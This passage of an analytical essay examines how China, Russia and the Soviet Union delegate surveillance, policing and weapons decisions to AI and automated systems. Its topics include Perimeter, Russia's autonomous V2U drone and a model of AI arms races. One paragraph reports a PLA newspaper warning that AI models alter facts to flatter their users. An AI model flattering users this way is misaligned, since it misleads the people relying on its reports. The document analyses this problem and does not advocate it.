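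The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) traces this use of AI from surveillance to prison in ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025). AI helps to draft indictments and sentences, and prison systems monitor inmates' faces and emotions, according to the institute's summary in The Strategist. The main systems for watching officials, police and the public compare as follows:

| System | Whom it covers | What the software does | Who decides | Level |
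|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust | Officials | Estimates the chance of corruption | Discipline inspectors | 2 |
| Guizhou tracking system | Police officers | Reports where they are | Probably their commanders | 1 at most |
| Prosecutors' software | Suspects | Suggests detention and predicts sentences | Prosecutors and judges | 2 |
| Prison monitoring | Prisoners | Reads faces for emotion | Probably prison staff | 1 |
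| Xinjiang platform | Residents | Flags people for the police | Police, largely by fixed rules | 2, perhaps close to 3 |

Officially, people make every decision, but their review may be as hasty as it reportedly was with Israel's Lavender. Nobody has published figures on how often Chinese prosecutors or police reject a recommendation, so it is hard to tell how many of these systems are at level 2 in practice.

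Xinjiang is the clearest exception to the regime's apparent restraint. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues describe a system that monitors Uyghurs there by combining biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores. The fixed rules suggest that officers may have little left to decide once the platform has flagged someone. The government has long treated Xinjiang as a threat to its security, so it may rely least on human judgement in the part of China where it feels least safe. This supports the view that insecurity speeds delegation, but one region cannot establish it, particularly since Uyghurs have little power to resist a system that other citizens might not accept.

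### Caution, self-interest or technical limits?

Chinese leaders may be deliberately cautious about handing security work to AI, since they have repeatedly put political control ahead of rapid adoption. Since 2022 the internet regulator has made large platforms register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as Anastasopoulos and Lian explain. Rules for generative AI also require human review of politically sensitive functions. A government that watches companies' software this closely could well be wary of its own. ASPI argues in The Strategist that China's definition of AI safety places regime security above human wellbeing. If so, a police system that nobody could stop would count as unsafe, but the same definition can also justify more surveillance, because an undetected protest would threaten the regime too.

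Bureaucratic self-interest explains who accepted which systems. Officials have taken up software that shortens their paperwork and leaves them the final approval, but some switched off the system that examined their own finances. A "supportive" role for AI suits every department that would otherwise lose staff or authority. The Shenzhen judges may be right about the danger of hollowed-out courts, but they are also defending their own jobs.

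Technical limits would have kept people in charge whatever the leadership wanted. Zero Trust could not explain its conclusions. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that AI is good at confirming the identity of a known suspect but much less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions. Censorship adds to these limits. The political scientist Molly Roberts tells Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that DeepSeek refused to answer, or gave wrong answers, when she used it on some Chinese legal documents. Filters deleted her colleague Jennifer Pan's whole conversation about tickets for the Great Wall because it touched on Mao Zedong. The police could run a version without these filters, but it would still have learned from censored Chinese text.

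China may also need AI less than other autocracies do. Carrozza and colleagues stress that control there still rests on neighbourhood committees, party cadres and community police stations. A regime with so many loyal people can wait before handing their work to AI. They also note that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded rising dissent, so surveillance has not removed the threat. If protests alone made governments hand decisions to AI, China should have moved further by now, unless most of these protests are about unpaid wages and seized land and do not frighten its leaders.

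The record fits self-interest and technical limits somewhat better than it fits deliberate caution. Chinese police and inspectors left decisions to people long before the 2025 guidelines, when their software could do little more than assist. The guidelines largely formalized existing practice. Caution may matter more from now on, because agents can carry out tasks that earlier software could not, and because the rules on blocking agents came before the police were widely known to use them.

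### Is China under Xi still a party-based regime?

China is a weaker example of a party-based regime than it was before Xi. The classification by Geddes and colleagues does not cover his rule, but by its criteria he has moved China towards personalism. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

The purges support the same conclusion. The number of high-ranking officials under investigation rose by a quarter in 2024 to 56, according to figures Kam quotes in RSIS's commentary. Those purged include two former defence ministers and most of the commanders Xi himself appointed to the Central Military Commission. Kam sees the military purge as a way for Xi to reassert political control as much as to enforce discipline.

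However, Xi rules through the party and has not replaced it. Its discipline commission investigates his targets, and its branches reach into every county, so it could probably survive him. China under him is best described as a party-based regime that has become much more personalist.

This makes it harder to credit the party's institutions with whatever restraint China has shown. If senior colleagues were holding delegation back, the restraint should have weakened as Xi removed them. The record on monitoring officials partly fits this, since counties were switching off Zero Trust by 2019 and Xi was promoting new tools for supervising officials by 2026. But software improved enormously in those seven years, which could also explain the change. And Xi was already very powerful in 2019, yet there is no public sign that he tried to save Zero Trust. Even a leader with the power to dismiss a defence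 minister may be unable to make poor counties share their data, or may not think it worth the trouble.

Checks on the leader do not explain the rules on human control. Chinese agencies issued them in 2025 and 2026, when Xi had fewer colleagues who could restrain him than at any earlier point in his rule. Unless those agencies acted against his wishes, which is unlikely, the rules show that a leader with very few checks on his power can also want people to keep the final decision.

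## Does foreign competition push rulers to delegate?

China's police can leave final decisions to people partly because protesters have no machines that react faster than an officer can, but its army has to prepare for opponents who may have them. Speed and competence matter more in war than in policing. A ruler can last for years with mediocre secret police, but an army that needs an hour to approve a strike will struggle against one that needs a minute, however loyal its commanders are. For the same reason, weakening the army to prevent coups is more dangerous for a ruler who faces invasion.

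Soldiers are generally more willing to fire on an invader than on their neighbours, so disobedience is less of a problem in a foreign war. A foreign threat therefore gives rulers more reason to use machines if they fight better than people, but less reason to use them as a safeguard against soldiers who refuse orders.

Losing a war can end a ruler's reign and his life, but it doesn't always. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. An American-led invasion removed him from power in 2003, and Iraq's new government hanged him. A ruler who expects defeat to kill him may be less careful with AI than one who expects to survive it, and may accept almost any system that improves his chances.

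### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

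A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can expect to gain by winning. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI may work. Overtaking is worthwhile if

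s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe. Two examples of each show how much the size of the lead matters:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk of disaster if losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Risk if losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
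|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A ruler's e depends partly on what would happen to him after a defeat, so it should usually be higher for a personalist ruler than for a party leader. Protesters are rarely close competitors in building security AI, so a ruler who fears only them has a large lead and can take his time testing a system.

The model fits war less well in other respects. It assumes a single race that one team wins outright, whereas an army can replace a bad drone with a better one next month. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, although a drone that picks the wrong target mainly harms the people below it. Finally, it assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in a discussion of the paper titled *AI arms race*, that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world. An army has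 no use for drones that attack its own trenches, so competition should discourage such failures even as it encourages others.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

During the Cold War, the Soviet leadership feared that an American nuclear strike would kill it before it could order retaliation. Blair (2014), a researcher and former American missile launch officer, writes that both superpowers' leaders were easy to kill or cut off from their weapons. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that the military was "very much afraid" of a first strike (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*).

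The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it, explained how it worked to the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). A high official would switch it on in a crisis, and it would use seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found signs of one, it would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down. If the links were dead, it would pass the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

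If that person decided to launch, special command missiles would take off first and radio orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, so the launch could bypass the crews in the field completely. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Soviets rehearsed this in November 1984, when one missile relayed a launch order to another that flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

Former insiders disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch:

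| Source | Connection to the system | Who would decide to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The machine, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Blair's interviewees | Designers and operators | The machine, while a small team carried out mechanical steps |
| Yarynich | Former colonel who helped build it | The person on duty in the bunker |
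| Andrian Danilevich | Former adviser to the chief of the General Staff | People, because work on an automatic trigger stopped |

According to the summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), Danilevich said the Soviets considered automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable. This fits Yarynich's statement that the high command rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. But other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger was in place, and Korobushin's former job makes his account hard to dismiss. The interviewees may have been describing different versions of the system.

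Blair's and Yarynich's accounts are closer than they seem. Both put a few people in a bunker, but they differ over whether those people could refuse to launch. Even if they could, they would have had a checklist to follow and strong evidence that the enemy had just destroyed their country. Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, and Yarynich could not say.

If Yarynich is right, Perimeter left the decision to a person and automated the steps before and after it. If Korobushin is right, Perimeter was at level 4, although it used fixed rules and not AI. Both say that the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis. This is unusually direct evidence that rulers planned to delegate more when they felt more threatened.

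However, the Soviet leaders were planning for a time when they would probably be dead, so they did not have to worry about losing a decision to the system. A ruler who automates his palace guard gives up control while he is alive and would still want it.

Perimeter may also have kept Soviet leaders from having to rush their decisions. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit. Thompson's sources say a leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch on Perimeter and wait, because he knew retaliation would follow even if he died. Time also mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, according to Robert F. Kennedy, who thought his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours (quoted in MacAskill 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence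 Explosion*).

This was probably not the original purpose. Blair dates the design to the 1970s, before the Pershings arrived, and people who built a doomsday machine have a reason to describe it as a safety device. But the example shows that delegating one decision to a machine can give people more time to make another.

The United States faced the same threat but relied more on people. It authorized some commanders in advance to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership, and it kept aircraft aloft with crews who could order a launch. Thompson says the Americans feared an accident, which is a simpler explanation than Soviet leaders trusting their officers less. According to Yarynich, the Soviet leaders also trusted an officer, who might have been only 25, with the last step.

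### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Russia has probably gone further with much smaller weapons. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous attack drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. V2Us have also chosen targets independently and flown in groups, apparently recognising one another by painted markings. Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U even though it has caused civilian casualties.

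If this is right, the V2U is at level 4, the highest level of delegation. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody controls the drone in flight. How it selects targets is less certain, because Ukrainian analysts infer this from its software and behaviour. People still choose where and when to launch it, and perhaps what kinds of target it may attack.

Russia has other such projects besides the V2U. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that in June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and radio control, and that in 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which finds and strikes targets on its own. Frontliner is a Ukrainian outlet, and a newly unveiled weapon may perform worse in combat than claimed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, judged in June 2025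 that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived, but most of the evidence for full autonomy is more recent.

Russia seems to use autonomous drones mainly because of jamming. Both armies block radio and satellite signals, so a drone that depends on a pilot may lose contact before it reaches its target, while one that can steer itself and choose its own target can continue. This reason has nothing to do with the pilot's loyalty, and Russia might have kept pilots in control if the signal had been reliable.

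The Kremlin also did not impose these weapons. Bondar describes how civilian engineers and volunteers test new drones in garages, and the state pays to mass-produce those that work at the front, such as the Molniya. In war, autonomous weapons that work therefore spread even if the ruler never decided that he wanted them.

Russia's official doctrine is more conservative. AI is supposed to process sensor data and recommend actions while commanders keep formal authority, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, published by CSIS, the American think tank where Bondar works. The same army can follow this doctrine at headquarters and use V2Us at the front, where a commander decides to send a drone into an area but the drone may select whom to kill.

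Ukraine is fighting for its survival and so is in greater danger than Russia, yet it appears to have delegated less to AI. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions about whom to attack. This may reflect democratic scruples, dependence on Western allies or delays in the technology. The difference may not last, because each side quickly copies the other's successful drones. But the comparison shows that the severity of a foreign threat does not by itself determine how much a government delegates.

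### Speed and party command in China

China is not at war, but its officers feel the same pull towards faster decisions. If an opponent's systems respond in seconds, an officer who has to approve every action delays the army's response. In 2017 Xi Jinping called for the army to speed up "intelligentization", its term for using AI and other advanced technology in defence, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected AI and human officers to share command and decision-making as a matter of course.

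The Communist Party, however, demands absolute command over the PLA. Software should appeal to the party because it has no political ambitions, but if the software selects targets, the party does not make that decision. A system that speeds up the PLA can therefore weaken the party's command even if every officer is loyal.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, describe a continuing debate among PLA writers over AI and autonomy. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, though a distant one, and list political risk, bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles.

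In public, the army has sided with human control. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on an article arguing that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to human operators, so that somebody is accountable. The count published by War on the Rocks found that the army newspaper repeated this message far more often in 2025 than in 2018. In March 2026 a defence spokesman warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to "technological runaway", according to China Daily (2026). He was also criticising countries that use a lead in AI to seek military dominance, so his words are better evidence of China's diplomacy than of its weapons programmes.

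A warning about flattery is more convincing because it concerns the PLA's own systems. Liu reports in the South China Morning Post that the army newspaper called it a "severe threat" when AI models change facts to suit their users' beliefs. A Royal Australian Air Force commentary adds that political pressure distorts the data the PLA's AI depends on. A leader who turns to AI because he distrusts his officers' reports may get the same information from the AI and trust it more because it comes from a machine.

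The phrase "final authority" could also let the army have both speed and human command. A general could approve an area, a period and a list of target types, then let drones find and attack targets within those limits. In one sense he would have made the final decision, and the party could hold him responsible for it. These public statements don't clearly forbid this.

### Agreements with Washington

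The clearest limit on delegation applies to nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using them. If the rule also covered older forms of automation, it would allow Perimeter as Yarynich describes it but not as Korobushin does. Both leaders gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision, and the statement provides no way to check compliance. It also does not mention conventional weapons, where pressure to act faster is already changing what armies do.

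Xi and Donald Trump later discussed AI more broadly. In September 2026, after their summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could help one side explain that a drone had malfunctioned before the other side treated the malfunction as an attack.

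Whether talks would reduce the pressure to delegate depends on what they change. Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Real armies usually know something about themselves, so the more useful comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing both sides'. For two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

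| | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | 67% | 67% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 56% | 42% |

In this example, sharing information doesn't help bitter enemies, but it does help rivals who could tolerate losing. Talks that convinced each leader he would survive the other's success would do more good than talks that only revealed what each side had built.

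### From the battlefield to the street

Foreign competition would matter much more for domestic security if rulers used their military systems at home. In Russia, the best-documented transfer goes the other way. Bondar finds that Russia integrates AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they can train their software on civilian and security data before adapting it for war. China's Fuxi robot comes from an arms maker but was trained on police data, so it is not a battlefield weapon repurposed for crowd control.

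Still, the war is producing data and specialists that a ruler could use at home. In 2025 the Russian military began to collect drone video, strike results and each pilot's performance under a personal identifier, according to CSIS. The stated uses are training, analysis and building better AI. A ruler who distrusts his soldiers could also use the records to detect when a pilot has started to miss on purpose. Russia also expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, and the police could recruit some of them.

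The V2U's autonomy would be less useful to the police. They seldom need a drone that can work without a signal, because the state controls the local networks, and they usually want to arrest people rather than kill them. Mistakes would also be more dangerous for the ruler. Killing the wrong person in Moscow could set off protests, while the same mistake in Ukraine does little to threaten Putin's rule. This may be why Russia can tolerate the V2U's civilian casualties abroad, while no autocracy is publicly known to have used such a weapon on its own population.

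An armed mutiny would be an exception. Software trained in Ukraine might have recognised the Wagner column of 2023 as a target, and autonomous drones could have attacked it without relying on hesitant pilots to fire on fellow Russians. But the guardianship dilemma would then have applied to whoever commanded the drones.

A foreign threat pushes rulers towards delegation more clearly than a domestic one does, at least on the battlefield. After unrest, governments have mostly bought tools that detect people, whereas the war in Ukraine has probably produced weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. The reason for delegating is also easier to identify in war, since jamming makes human control unreliable whoever the pilot is. But jamming affects secure and insecure rulers alike, and democracies too, so the V2U is weak evidence of whether a ruler who fears his own people or officers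 would trust a machine to protect him.
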